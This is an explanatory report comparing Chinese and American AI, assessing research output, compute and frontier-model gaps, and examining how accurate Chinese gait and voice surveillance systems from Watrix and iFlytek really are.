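# China's AI capabilities: surveillance systems, research strength and the distance to frontier models

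## What is compared when China's AI is assessed

The United States and China produce most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and researchers try to measure the gap between the two countries, and their findings are relevant to US trade restrictions and American debates over AI regulation. A common view is that China excels at surveillance of its own population and has many researchers, but that its general-purpose AI models imitate and trail American ones. A 2023 essay was more sceptical, arguing that Americans overstate China's strength in AI altogether.

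Claims about China's surveillance systems, its research strength and its distance to frontier models each need their own evidence. The error rate of a face recognition system is not evidence of whether a Chinese company trained its chatbot on ChatGPT's answers, and a count of research papers can't establish either one.

The Chinese government gave a similar account in July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the targets as AI "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, some world-leading technologies by 2025, and status as the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The State Council was making the case for a national programme rather than reporting measurements when it claimed world leadership in voice and visual recognition and conceded that China lacked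 major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also called for more work on biometric identification and police products.

### The main Chinese organisations

Mostly different companies build China's surveillance systems and its general-purpose models, although SenseTime, iFlytek, Alibaba and Huawei have worked on both.

- The Ministry of Public Security heads the national police.
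- SenseTime, from Hong Kong, sells face recognition and other image-analysis software.
- Megvii, a Beijing company, sells face recognition software under the name Face++.
- Hikvision, a Hangzhou company under state control, is one of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras.
- Dahua, also from Hangzhou, is Hikvision's main Chinese competitor.
- iFlytek, from Hefei, specialises in speech recognition and voice analysis.
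- Watrix, a Beijing start-up, sells software that identifies people by the way they walk.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, publishes the Qwen family of models.
- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, became widely known with its R1 model in January 2025.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai makes the GLM models; according to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019 as Zhipu AI.
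- Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, designs the Ascend chips, the leading Chinese alternative to those of the American company Nvidia.

### Four things an assessment may measure

An assessment of a country's AI may concern its research output and people, the capability of its best model, its compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models), or its use of AI in the economy and the state. A country can lead on one of these and trail on another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, reports that Chinese work drew 20.6% of all citations to AI publications in 2024, compared with 12.6% for American work. But American organisations released 50 "notable" AI models in 2025, while Chinese organisations released 30.

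Both counts have limits. The publication data cover only work in English, and the database had no country for 39% of the 2024 publications. The model count includes only models that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates, and it credits a model to every country where at least one of its authors works. The tally of 50 to 30 therefore measures how much noteworthy work each country produces, not which country has the best model. Publication counts are also a poor measure of how many researchers a country has. Stanford HAI finds more AI researchers and developers in the United States than anywhere else, even though China publishes more.

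When most people say a country is "ahead" in AI, they mean that its models are more capable. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Testers compare such models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They can measure the gap as a difference in scores or as a lag, the time between a US model reaching some level and a Chinese model reaching it. The choice of unit affects how large the gap looks. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, while CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April.

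Estimates of China's share of AI compute depend on what the estimator counts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. The lower figure is based on who owns the chips rather than where they are, and it leaves out two large sources of compute, smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled through 2025 made up roughly a third of China's total compute, though the range is wide.

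National totals also differ from what one laboratory can put into one model. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) used public data to compare large training runs of 2025. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. That ratio does not measure how much better Grok 4 was, because compute is an input, and laboratories that are short of it have reason to use it sparingly. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute, but that Chinese companies had turned to cheaper designs and wide adoption instead.

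Surveillance mostly falls under deployment. A dense network of police cameras is evidence of spending, political priorities and weak legal limits on the police, but only testing can show whether the software behind the cameras recognises people reliably. Measures of deployment can also conflict. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, whereas Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the difference comes from the business model, since developers can download many of the leading Chinese models for free but have to pay for access to most of the top American ones.

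### How the systems learn

Face recognition software and chatbots both rely on neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers begin with random weights, feed in an example, and compare the output with the one they wanted. A formula turns the error into a single number, the loss *L*. Calculus then gives, for every weight *w*, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves the weight a little that way:

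*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. After enough repetitions over enough examples, the network also gives good outputs for cases that weren't in its training data.

The developers of a face recogniser fix its task in advance. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the weights until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The finished system can only compare faces. Building one mainly requires a large stock of photographs correctly labelled by identity.

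A large language model learns from a task that looks just as narrow, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. No one has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answer. But to predict well across books, program code, conversations and scientific papers, the network has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers call this stage pre-training. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples or rewards for good answers until it follows instructions. The resulting model is general-purpose, so a user can ask it for a translation, a proof or a working program, as well as for tasks that no developer had listed. Engineers and chips can move from face recognition to language models, but a police archive of labelled faces is of little help in teaching a model to write code. A lead or lag in one field is therefore weak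 evidence about the other.

Developers also differ in what they release. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's website or programming interface. Luong notes that most models called "open" come with weights but without the training data and code. Because the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones mostly closed, a comparison of release types is easy to mistake for a comparison of countries. For example, an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* placed the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. This gap between open and closed models may differ from the gap between Chinese and American models, since the best Chinese model on such a test may be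 closed.

### What an accuracy figure means in biometrics

Biometric verification checks whether a sample matches one claimed identity, as when a phone compares a face with its owner's. Biometric identification searches a database for the person whose face, voice or gait matches a sample. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, by Grother, Micheals and Phillips, treats verification as a search through a database of one. Identification is harder because every additional person in the database adds another chance of a mistake.

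Developers often report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top match is the correct person, counting only searches for people who are in the database. But most people who pass a camera in a railway station are on no watch list, and a system that always returns its best match will misidentify every one of them. Rank-1 accuracy does not include these errors.

The false match rate does capture them. It is the share of comparisons between different people in which a system wrongly declares a match. Operators can lower it by requiring a closer resemblance, but the system then misses more genuine matches. For this reason, Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told GCN (2018), a magazine on government computing, that accuracy cannot be stated as a single percentage. Testers plot the false match rate against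 the rate of missed matches.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives a simple rule for carrying the false match rate over to a search. If the false match rate (FMR) is much smaller than 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people in the database, then

chance of a false alarm per search ≈ FMR × *N*

where a false alarm means that a search for someone who is not in the database returns a match anyway. Take a false match rate of one in a million, which would be ample for unlocking a phone. With 100,000 people in the database, about one such search in ten produces a false alarm. With ten million people the approximation no longer holds, but if the errors are independent of one another, an average search turns up ten strangers and a false alarm is almost certain. Not every algorithm behaves this way, and NIST points to one whose false alarms do not grow in proportion to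 the database.

The harm a false alarm does depends on who sees it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes investigation, in which the system applies no threshold and an examiner reviews a list of candidates, from identification in the narrower sense, in which only matches above a threshold count. A detective with time to check twenty candidates can work with a system that would be useless for automatic alerts. A claim such as "95% accurate" means little until the vendor says which task it refers to, how large the database was, and whether everyone tested was in it.

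### Three senses of "copycat"

People who call Chinese AI a copy may mean that a lab reused a published design, trained its model on another model's outputs, or followed a research direction that others had shown to work. These practices differ in legality and in what they indicate about the lab's skill.

AI developers everywhere commonly reuse published designs. Nearly all large language models, American and Chinese, are variants of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Reuse is generally lawful if the user respects any patents and the licence on published code or weights, which may require credit to the original developer or restrict commercial use. It is weak evidence of a lack of skill, since two laboratories with the same design can produce very different models, depending on their data, engineering and compute. A developer that starts from another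 company's trained weights relies more on that company's work, because it avoids much of the cost of pre-training.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is an ordinary technique that laboratories also apply to their own models. Luong describes how Z.ai trained separate expert models for reasoning, coding and other tasks, then used distillation to combine their abilities in one model. Legal problems arise when the outputs come from a competitor whose terms of service forbid such use, or when the buyer uses false accounts to hide its identity. Distilling a rival's model does show dependence, because it requires a better model to exist already. It is harder to say how much of a model's quality comes from distillation. Chan argues that it can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

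Following a known direction means building one's own version of something after another laboratory has proved it possible. This is normally lawful because anyone may use general ideas. The follower avoids the dead ends but still has to do the engineering, which takes skill, though not the skill of finding the direction. American laboratories have also followed Chinese work. Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising large "mixture-of-experts" designs among open models. These models cost less to run because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek did not invent the approach, but leading models in both countries now use it.

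## Identifying people by how they walk: Watrix

Gait recognition identifies people by their body shape and the way they walk. It needs no view of the face and works on ordinary surveillance footage taken from a distance, which makes it attractive to police. Watrix is one of the few companies that have tried to sell the technology. Huang Yongzhen, a former researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, co-founded it in 2016. According to Biometric Update's *Watrix raises 14m releases gait recognition solution*, the academy's Institute of Automation incubated the company.

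Watrix launched its gait software in October 2018. Huang, the chief executive, told China Daily that it could search an hour of video within ten minutes with 94% accuracy. A month later, an Associated Press story in the Taipei Times reported his claim that it worked from up to 50 metres away, even when people had turned their backs or covered their faces. The story also reported that police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using it. It described the software as less accurate than face recognition, but Huang said that 94% was good enough for commercial use and that customers could run both. At the time, the software could not identify people live, so users had to upload recorded video and wait.

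By February 2019, Huang was making larger claims. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix*, he said that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing had run trials, that accuracy "at the laboratory level" exceeded 96%, and that a second version could analyse live camera feeds across a very large city. Watrix was looking for investors at the time, having raised 100 million yuan in October and planning to raise another 200 to 300 million.

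The press reports leave out how Watrix tested its software. But academic research on gait recognition is public, and Watrix staff co-wrote several of the papers, so the published results are a reasonable guide to what the company could have achieved.

### From video to a match

A gait system must first separate the walker from the background. In a laboratory with a fixed camera, developers can do this mostly by subtracting a picture of the empty room from each frame. On a street, where the background moves and people pass in front of one another, they use a neural network that marks the pixels belonging to each person. Both methods turn each frame into a white silhouette on black, with no face, colour or texture, usually shrunk to 64 by 44 pixels. A sample is a short run of silhouettes, often thirty frames in training, which cover little more than a second.

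The next step, as in face recognition, turns the silhouettes into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Chao, He and colleagues (2018), in *GaitSet*, write it as

*f* = *H*(*G*(*F*(*X*)))

where *X* is the collection of silhouettes. *F* is a neural network that processes each silhouette separately and produces a grid of numbers describing its shape. *G* merges the grids into one, for example by keeping the highest value that occurs at each position in any frame. *H* cuts the merged grid into horizontal bands, so that the head, trunk and legs each contribute their own numbers, and converts every band into part of the final vector. In the version that Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Gait Recognition in the Wild*, tested, the vector has 15,872 numbers.

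To identify someone, the system computes the vector *q* for the new video and measures its distance from the vector *g* of every walk in the database:

*d*(*q*, *g*) = √ Σ (*qᵢ* − *gᵢ*)²

The walk at the smallest distance is the top match. These distances are only useful because of the training. The training program takes three walks at a time, two by the same person (*a* and *p*) and one by somebody else (*n*), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

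*L* = max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*)

The loss is zero when the stranger's walk is farther away than the person's own second walk by at least the margin *m*. Because the network learns to compare walks in general, it can compare those of people who weren't in its training data. Police could add a suspect to the database from a single clip without retraining the network.

### How the models differ

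Before GaitSet, most methods either merged all the silhouettes into one picture, which loses much of the movement, or processed them as an ordered video, which takes more computing and makes the network harder to train. GaitSet ignores the order of the frames because Chao and colleagues reasoned that a silhouette's shape shows which part of the stride it comes from. It can therefore combine frames from different cameras. With only seven frames per sample, it got 82.5% of searches right on a standard laboratory test.

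Later designs added components to capture finer detail. GaitPart analyses bands of the body separately, and GaitGL combines whole-body and local features across neighbouring frames. In *OpenGait*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2022) tested whether such components help outside the laboratory. They rebuilt the leading methods in an open-source library of the same name, then retested them with the special components removed or replaced. On surveillance footage, the components they examined improved accuracy little or not at all, and some reduced it. GaitPart's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.2% when the team replaced its signature layer with an ordinary one.

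Their own model, GaitBase, is deliberately simple. It keeps GaitSet's unordered frames and horizontal bands but uses a stronger, standard image network. The team trained it on silhouettes randomly flipped, rotated, distorted or partly erased to imitate the variety of real footage.

Many of the best recent models gain accuracy by adding information to silhouettes, which hide everything inside the body's outline, such as an arm in front of the chest. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws the walker's estimated joints and limbs inside the silhouette before the network processes it. Another model, MultiGait++, can combine silhouettes with maps of body parts and with the motion between frames.

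*Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou et al., 2026), co-written by Watrix's founder, keeps plain silhouettes but changes the training. Its model, Origins, also has to reconstruct the features of every walk from one shared template. This is meant to make the network describe a person's walk the same way with or without a coat.

### From the laboratory to the street

For years researchers mostly tested gait recognition on CASIA-B, a dataset the Institute of Automation recorded in 2006. Eleven cameras filmed 124 people walking a set course normally, with a bag and in a coat. Researchers usually train on 74 of the people and test on the other 50.

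Two newer datasets come from surveillance cameras. GREW has 26,345 people, recorded by 882 cameras in large public areas on one day in July 2020, and its test covers 6,000 of them. Gait3D has 4,000 people from 39 cameras in a supermarket, with 1,000 in the test. *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Multi-hop Temporal Switch* (2022) correctly describes Gait3D as an indoor scene, though Fan and colleagues call both datasets outdoor. In both datasets, nobody told the people where or how to walk.

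The table gives rank-1 accuracy in per cent, from the comparisons by Huang and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. A dash means neither comparison includes a figure. The size of Origins differs by dataset and is largest on GREW.

| Method | CASIA-B, normal | CASIA-B, bag | CASIA-B, coat | GREW | Gait3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People in the test* | *50* | *50* | *50* | *6,000* | *1,000* |
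| GaitSet (2018) | 95.0 | 87.2 | 70.4 | 46.3 | 36.7 |
| GaitGL (2021) | 97.4 | 94.5 | 83.6 | 47.3 | 29.7 |
| GaitBase (2022) | 97.6 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| SkeletonGait++ (2024) | – | – | – | 85.8 | 77.6 |
| Origins (2026) | 99.3 | 97.4 | 90.3 | 80.8 | 75.8 |
| MultiGait++ with Lin and colleagues' input (2026) | – | – | – | – | 85.6 |

GaitSet's accuracy on surveillance footage is less than half its score for normal walking in the laboratory. A method that scores higher on CASIA-B can also do worse outside the laboratory. GaitGL beats GaitBase on people in coats but identifies fewer than half as many people in the supermarket.

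The best scores in these comparisons are now about 86% on both surveillance datasets. The extra inputs seem to add several points, since *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 81.2% on GREW and 78.3% on Gait3D with silhouettes alone, close to the scores for Origins.

Accuracy falls from laboratory to street partly because the newer tests are larger, and a larger crowd contains more people who look alike. Guo and colleagues measured this on GREW with their own model, SPOSGait. It found the right person 83.2% of the time among 1,000 people and 74.8% among 6,000. After they added 233,857 walks by other people to the database, the figure was 68.6%.

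The setting affects accuracy more than the number of people does, though. GaitSet scores 87.1% on OU-MVLP, a Japanese laboratory dataset, compared with 46.3% on GREW, even though OU-MVLP's test has nearly as many people (5,154). OU-MVLP is also easier because it has no changes of clothing or luggage. The rest of the difference presumably comes from damaged silhouettes, awkward angles and people blocking one another from view. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the effect of blocked views on GREW, and the best method in its comparison identified only 26.2% of partly hidden walkers.

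The Gait3D scores also depend on training with footage from the same supermarket. Lin and colleagues' full model scores 81.6% on Gait3D after that training, but 26.3% or 28.8% when trained on one of two other datasets. Both of those are much smaller, which accounts for some of the drop. Still, a police force that connects a finished product to its own cameras is also using software trained on footage from elsewhere, unless the vendor retrains it on local footage.

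### What "94% accurate" leaves out

Watrix's 94% looks like a laboratory figure. It is close to the 95.0% that Chao and colleagues published a month later for 50 people walking normally, and well above every score in the table for surveillance footage, even those from eight years later. Huang's 2019 phrase, "at the laboratory level", also suggests this. But the press reports omit the test's name and the number of people in the database.

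They also don't say whether the right person had to be ranked first. On GREW, SkeletonGait++ ranks the right person first in 85.8% of searches and in the top ten in 94.3%. A vendor could honestly quote either number, and the second may be more useful to a detective who reviews a list of candidates.

Bags and coats make people harder to recognise in CASIA-B, because the reference recordings show only their normal walks. But on GREW, Guo and colleagues found that SPOSGait identified 79.5% of people with a handbag and only 62.3% of people carrying nothing. GREW's cameras recorded everyone on the same day, so a person with a handbag in one clip probably had it in the next. The most likely explanation is that the bag's outline helped identify them.

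A system like this could be useful for following a robber across a city for an afternoon, which is close to one of the uses Huang described. Finding the same man a year later from an old recording is harder, and GREW does not test it.

Accuracy also depends on the camera's angle. In one of Chao and colleagues' tests, with 62 people in coats, GaitSet's accuracy was 72.8% at the best angle. It dropped to 52.0% and 45.9% at the two extremes, where the camera is directly in front of or behind the walker.

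China Daily described Watrix's product as highly effective in weak light and on people who wear different clothes. Origins, an academic model, was tested on 850 people from the SUSTech1K dataset. It identifies 91.4% of them under normal conditions, 64.8% when their clothing changes and 29.6% at night. A commercial product may well do better, because Origins is a research model and the team could train it on only 200 people from this dataset. But the results come from a team that includes Watrix's founder, nearly eight years after the software's launch, so the original claim is hard to accept without a published test.

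For live use, police would also need to know the false match rate, which rank-1 tests such as CASIA-B's and GREW's do not measure. *Mind the Gap* includes a verification test on another dataset, with a false match rate of one in a hundred. At that rate, a search of a large database would return many wrong matches. The 94% figure is Watrix's own, and the company gave no false match rate with it.

### Who does the research

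Gait recognition research began outside China. Huang told the South China Morning Post that a study by DARPA, the US military's research agency, first inspired the work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Scientists in Japan and Britain were also working on gait more than a decade ago. Watrix therefore began by following research that others had started, which is the mildest of the three senses of "copycat".

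Chinese groups have since built most of the field's best-known tools and test data. Guo and colleagues list 24 gait datasets. Osaka University made eight of them, all under controlled conditions. Six come from uncontrolled settings, and Chinese groups made at least four of those: GREW, Gait3D, SUSTech1K and GaitLU-1M, which contains about a million unlabelled walks.

Researchers at Chinese universities also led the work on every method in the table above. They developed the OpenGait software too, and Fan and colleagues report that all ten top teams in a 2022 international competition built their entries on it. This is good evidence that China leads in this speciality, but it doesn't show what percentage of the research is Chinese, because a list of prominent datasets and methods leaves out most of the field's papers.

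Access to footage is probably part of the reason. For GREW, the authorities let Guo and colleagues use nearly 3,500 hours of video from public areas. The team put up signs to inform passers-by and offered to delete the data of anyone who wrote to them. Twenty people then spent three months labelling the identities of people in the footage. Researchers in countries with stricter privacy rules would find it harder to collect such a dataset.

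### Evidence of police use

The early reports differ on whether police were already using the product. On the day of the launch, Global Times' *Beijing firm unveils gait recognition tech* (2018) reported that the authorities would probably use it. China Daily wrote that public security officials had already tested it for more than 1,000 hours and that it had played a part in more than 20 cases. A month later, the Taipei Times reported that police in two cities were "already" using it. These accounts are compatible if "using" meant trials, which is how Huang described it in February 2019.

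The Taipei Times and South China Morning Post stories quote no police officers and cite no contracts or court cases. The Taipei Times also reports that security officials in Xinjiang, where the state already keeps the Muslim population under intense surveillance, had expressed interest in the software, but this doesn't show that they bought it.

Procurement notices, police technical standards and court judgments since 2020 would be much stronger evidence than interviews with a chief executive. Without them, the public evidence that Chinese police routinely identify people by gait is weak.

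Researchers have also been cautious. Guo and colleagues, several of them at Tsinghua University and Beijing companies, wrote that the technique was not yet in wide use. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), three of them from Watrix, still argue in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* that networks trained only on the limited gait databases struggle to learn features general enough for practical use.

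Police outside China also use gait analysis. Osaka University has worked with Japan's National Police Agency on a pilot since 2013, three years before Huang founded Watrix. Biometric Update's *Indian police turn to gait biometrics in high profile murder investigation* describes a 2026 case in India and mentions a murder trial in the European Union that used gait evidence in 2025. In both cases, investigators already had a suspect and compared that person's walk with the footage, which is far easier than searching a city. Even so, a former Delhi police officer told the broadcaster NDTV that gait analysis is not conclusive on its own and can only strengthen a case with other evidence.

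## Identifying people by voice: iFlytek and the police database

The evidence that Chinese police use voice recognition is stronger than the evidence on gait recognition. In 2017, the campaign group Human Rights Watch used official tenders and police reports to describe a national database of "voice patterns", which the Ministry of Public Security began building in 2012. The ministry chose Anhui, iFlytek's home province, as one of the pilots. The provincial police ordered faster progress in 2014, bureaus across Anhui bought collection systems, and by 2015 police there had collected 70,000 voice patterns. By comparison, national police databases held over a billion faces and 40 million DNA samples.

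Officers took the voice samples along with fingerprints, photographs and DNA, including from people suspected of minor offences. They also recorded migrant workers in Anhui, Uyghur migrants in the central city of Zhengzhou, and passport applicants in Xinjiang, where one police station reported monthly quotas for collecting biometrics. The databases link each voice to an identity number, which connects it to records such as the person's home address, ethnicity and hotel stays.

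iFlytek was the designated supplier of the collection systems that police in Anhui and Xinjiang bought. Its website said that it had helped the ministry build the national database and had developed China's first "mass automated voice recognition and monitoring system". In February 2017, the news site The Paper described an Anhui trial of a system that iFlytek and a telecommunications company had set up. It listened to phone conversations live and alerted police when it recognised a targeted voice. In one case it picked out a scammer who was talking a woman through a bank transfer, and the police cut the call off.

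Tenders and police reports are good evidence of what the police bought and whom they recorded. The account of live monitoring is less well supported, because it relies on iFlytek's publicity and a news report that has since been deleted in China. Human Rights Watch wrote to iFlytek in August 2017 about its work for the ministry and got no answer. It found no public policy document that justified the database. Scientists leading the work wrote in academic articles that its purpose was to identify speakers in recordings connected with crimes. In 2014, iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, had argued for a broader purpose, urging the national legislature to speed up work on the database for counter-terrorism.

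### From sound to a similarity score

iFlytek sells both speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, and speech recognition, which transcribes the words and ideally gives the same result whoever says them. Human Rights Watch credits the company with 80% of China's speech recognition technology, but that market share is weak evidence of how well its products tell voices apart.

*Kiwano* (Rouvier and Bousquet, 2026), a paper on an open-source toolkit, describes a typical speaker recognition system. The software cuts a recording into 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. In each window it measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches, and takes the logarithm. One second of speech becomes about a hundred rows of 80 numbers, which reflect the pitch of the voice and the resonances of the throat and mouth as well as the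 words.

A neural network processes the rows, and a pooling step merges them, for example by taking their average and spread. The result is a vector of 256 numbers, however long the recording was. Developers train the network to identify which of 5,994 people is speaking. Before grading each guess, they subtract a margin from the correct person's similarity score, so the network has to separate the voices clearly. After training, they discard the guessing stage and keep the part that produces the vector, which also works for people outside the training data.

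The system compares the vector *q* of a new recording with a stored vector *g* by the angle between them:

*s*(*q*, *g*) = Σ *qᵢgᵢ* / (√Σ*qᵢ*² × √Σ*gᵢ*²)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in exactly the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The operator sets a threshold *θ* and counts any score of at least *θ* as a match. As in other biometric systems, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed matches.

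Researchers usually summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the share of genuine matches the system misses. Random guessing gives 50%. Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) point out in *VoxWatch* that real services seldom use this threshold, so the figure is better for comparing systems than for predicting how many mistakes the police will make.

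### Celebrities, difficult recordings and telephone calls

The most common test uses VoxCeleb1, which has more than 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities. Error rates on it have fallen quickly. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) gives an equal error rate of 8.8% for an older statistical method and 0.8% for a later neural network. Li, Cheng and Li (2025) reduced the rate to 0.12% in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*.

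CN-Celeb is much harder. It has 3,000 Chinese speakers in 11 genres, from interviews to singing, so two recordings of the same person may sound very different. The newest results in the table below, from October 2026, come from *Manifold-Constrained Residual Adaptation with Frame-Adaptive Layer Aggregation for Speaker Verification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *TS-SP* (2026), a study of general-purpose audio models. The figures are equal error rates in per cent.

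| Source | System | VoxCeleb1-O | CN-Celeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouvier and Bousquet | Network trained only on VoxCeleb | 0.50 | 10.27 |
| Jin and colleagues | Large speech model with a few thousand added parameters | 0.66 | 8.47 |
| Jin and colleagues, citing earlier work | The same speech model, fully retrained | 0.38 | 7.25 |
| Li and colleagues | Larger multilingual speech model, before final tuning | 0.23 | 4.67 |
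| *TS-SP* | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, no special training | 32.03 | 31.93 |

The middle three systems were trained on Chinese recordings for the CN-Celeb test. This helps, but even the best of them makes about twenty times as many errors on that test as on VoxCeleb. Qwen can follow spoken instructions, but it barely tells speakers apart and does badly on both tests.

Neither collection consists of phone calls, the kind of audio iFlytek's police system monitors. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (2025) notes that researchers have somewhat neglected telephone speech. Phone networks compress the sound and often sample it only 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz. NIST has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996, with a focus on noisy telephone conversations. In *NIST SRE CTS Superset* (2021), NIST's baseline system had an equal error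 rate of 4.4% to 4.7% on calls. The system was a reference point for competitors to beat, and NIST built it without outside training data such as VoxCeleb.

The 2024 evaluation came closer to police conditions. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams took part and that NIST added shorter test recordings and recordings of several people. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how the results varied with the language and the amount of stored speech.

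Police in Xinjiang and Tibet may record someone in Mandarin and later intercept a call in Uyghur or Tibetan. Researchers treat matching a voice across languages as an unsolved problem, and the *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026) sets up a competition on it with about 40 languages. iFlytek has said it can build systems for Uyghur and Tibetan. Human Rights Watch asked companies to enter this kind of surveillance software in public accuracy tests that include minority languages.

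### Searching 70,000 voices

As with faces, false matches multiply with the size of the database. At a false match rate of 1%, a call from someone who is not in the Anhui database would produce

0.01 × 70,000 = 700 false matches

The best equal error rate on VoxCeleb, 0.12%, would still produce 84 errors, and the best on CN-Celeb, 4.67%, would produce nearly 3,300.

Police could set a stricter threshold and accept more misses. Peri and colleagues tested this with watchlists of celebrity voices and a threshold that missed 5% of the people on the list. With one network, the share of unlisted speakers who set off a false alarm rose from 2.4% to 16.1% as the list grew from 50 voices to 500. With a stronger network, the share was only 3.7% for a list of 1,210 voices. If that network's errors are independent, it makes about one false match in 32,000 comparisons, or roughly two per call in a database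 of 70,000. A loose threshold would produce the 700 false matches, but a good system with good recordings can produce far fewer.

A national database would still be out of its reach. Suppose the police will tolerate one false match per hundred searches. The required rate is then 0.01 divided by the number of stored voices:

| Stored voices | False match rate needed |
|---|---|
| 70,000 (Anhui, 2015) | 1 in 7 million |
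| 1 billion (the size of the police face collection) | 1 in 100 billion |

The second rate is about three million times lower than the one estimated from the celebrity watchlists. The standard VoxCeleb test has 37,720 comparisons, too few to show whether a system meets either target.

In *VoxBlink2*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how many people a strict system misses. With one false alarm allowed per thousand searches and one stored recording per person, the system correctly identified 88% of the people it should have found among 60 stored voices, but only 21% among 6,000. Allowing one false alarm per hundred searches raised the 21% to 66%. Labelling errors may explain part of the drop with more voices, because the test recordings come from an older collection that had many such errors, although the portion used had been cleaned. The research was part of a project with China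 Mobile, the state-owned phone company, to develop a large voiceprint model for telephone calls.

Live monitoring reverses the search by checking many calls against a short list of targets. If police screened a million calls a day at the 3.7% false alarm rate, they would get 37,000 false alarms a day. In 2017, an unnamed expert told Human Rights Watch that a system could listen to at most 50 lines at once for a single voice. Both limits suggest the Anhui trial was narrow.

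Police can make voice identification easier by searching fewer people. They might compare a ransom call only with the voices of known kidnappers, or check whether the person speaking on a phone is its registered owner. The system can also rank candidates for a detective to check by ear. These uses are realistic with current error rates, but a mistake could do serious harm in a country where, as Human Rights Watch notes, courts convict more than 99% of defendants.

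### iFlytek's forecast and what followed

iFlytek expected its phone system to spread quickly. Fu Zhonghua, deputy head of its research centre, said around the turn of 2020 that the company had been testing it since 2018 and expected nationwide deployment in two to three years. Biometric Update's *iFLyTek develops voice recognition for law enforcement* reported the forecast shortly after the US government put iFlytek on its Entity List. According to ID Tech Wire, the company was also trialling a version that would end a call automatically if it suspected a scammer. With that version, a false match would cut off an innocent caller before anyone had checked it.

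Fu's deadline passed by 2023, and it remains unclear whether the national rollout took place, but there is evidence that police kept collecting voices. A 2022 New York Times investigation, which Ohio State University's *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022) excerpts, found police attaching sound recorders to face recognition cameras. In the southern city of Zhongshan, police asked bidders for devices that could record speech within at least 300 feet (about 90 metres) of a camera, and for software to add the voice prints to a database. IAPP's *Chinese government bidding documents show scope of surveillance* notes that the investigation used more than 100,000 bidding records.

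A bidding document shows what the police wanted, but the equipment may not have worked as they hoped. Distance alone makes voices harder to recognise. The network that Rouvier and Bousquet tested had an equal error rate of 3.65% on meetings recorded with distant microphones, seven times its rate on VoxCeleb. Recording conditions are much worse on a street 90 metres across.

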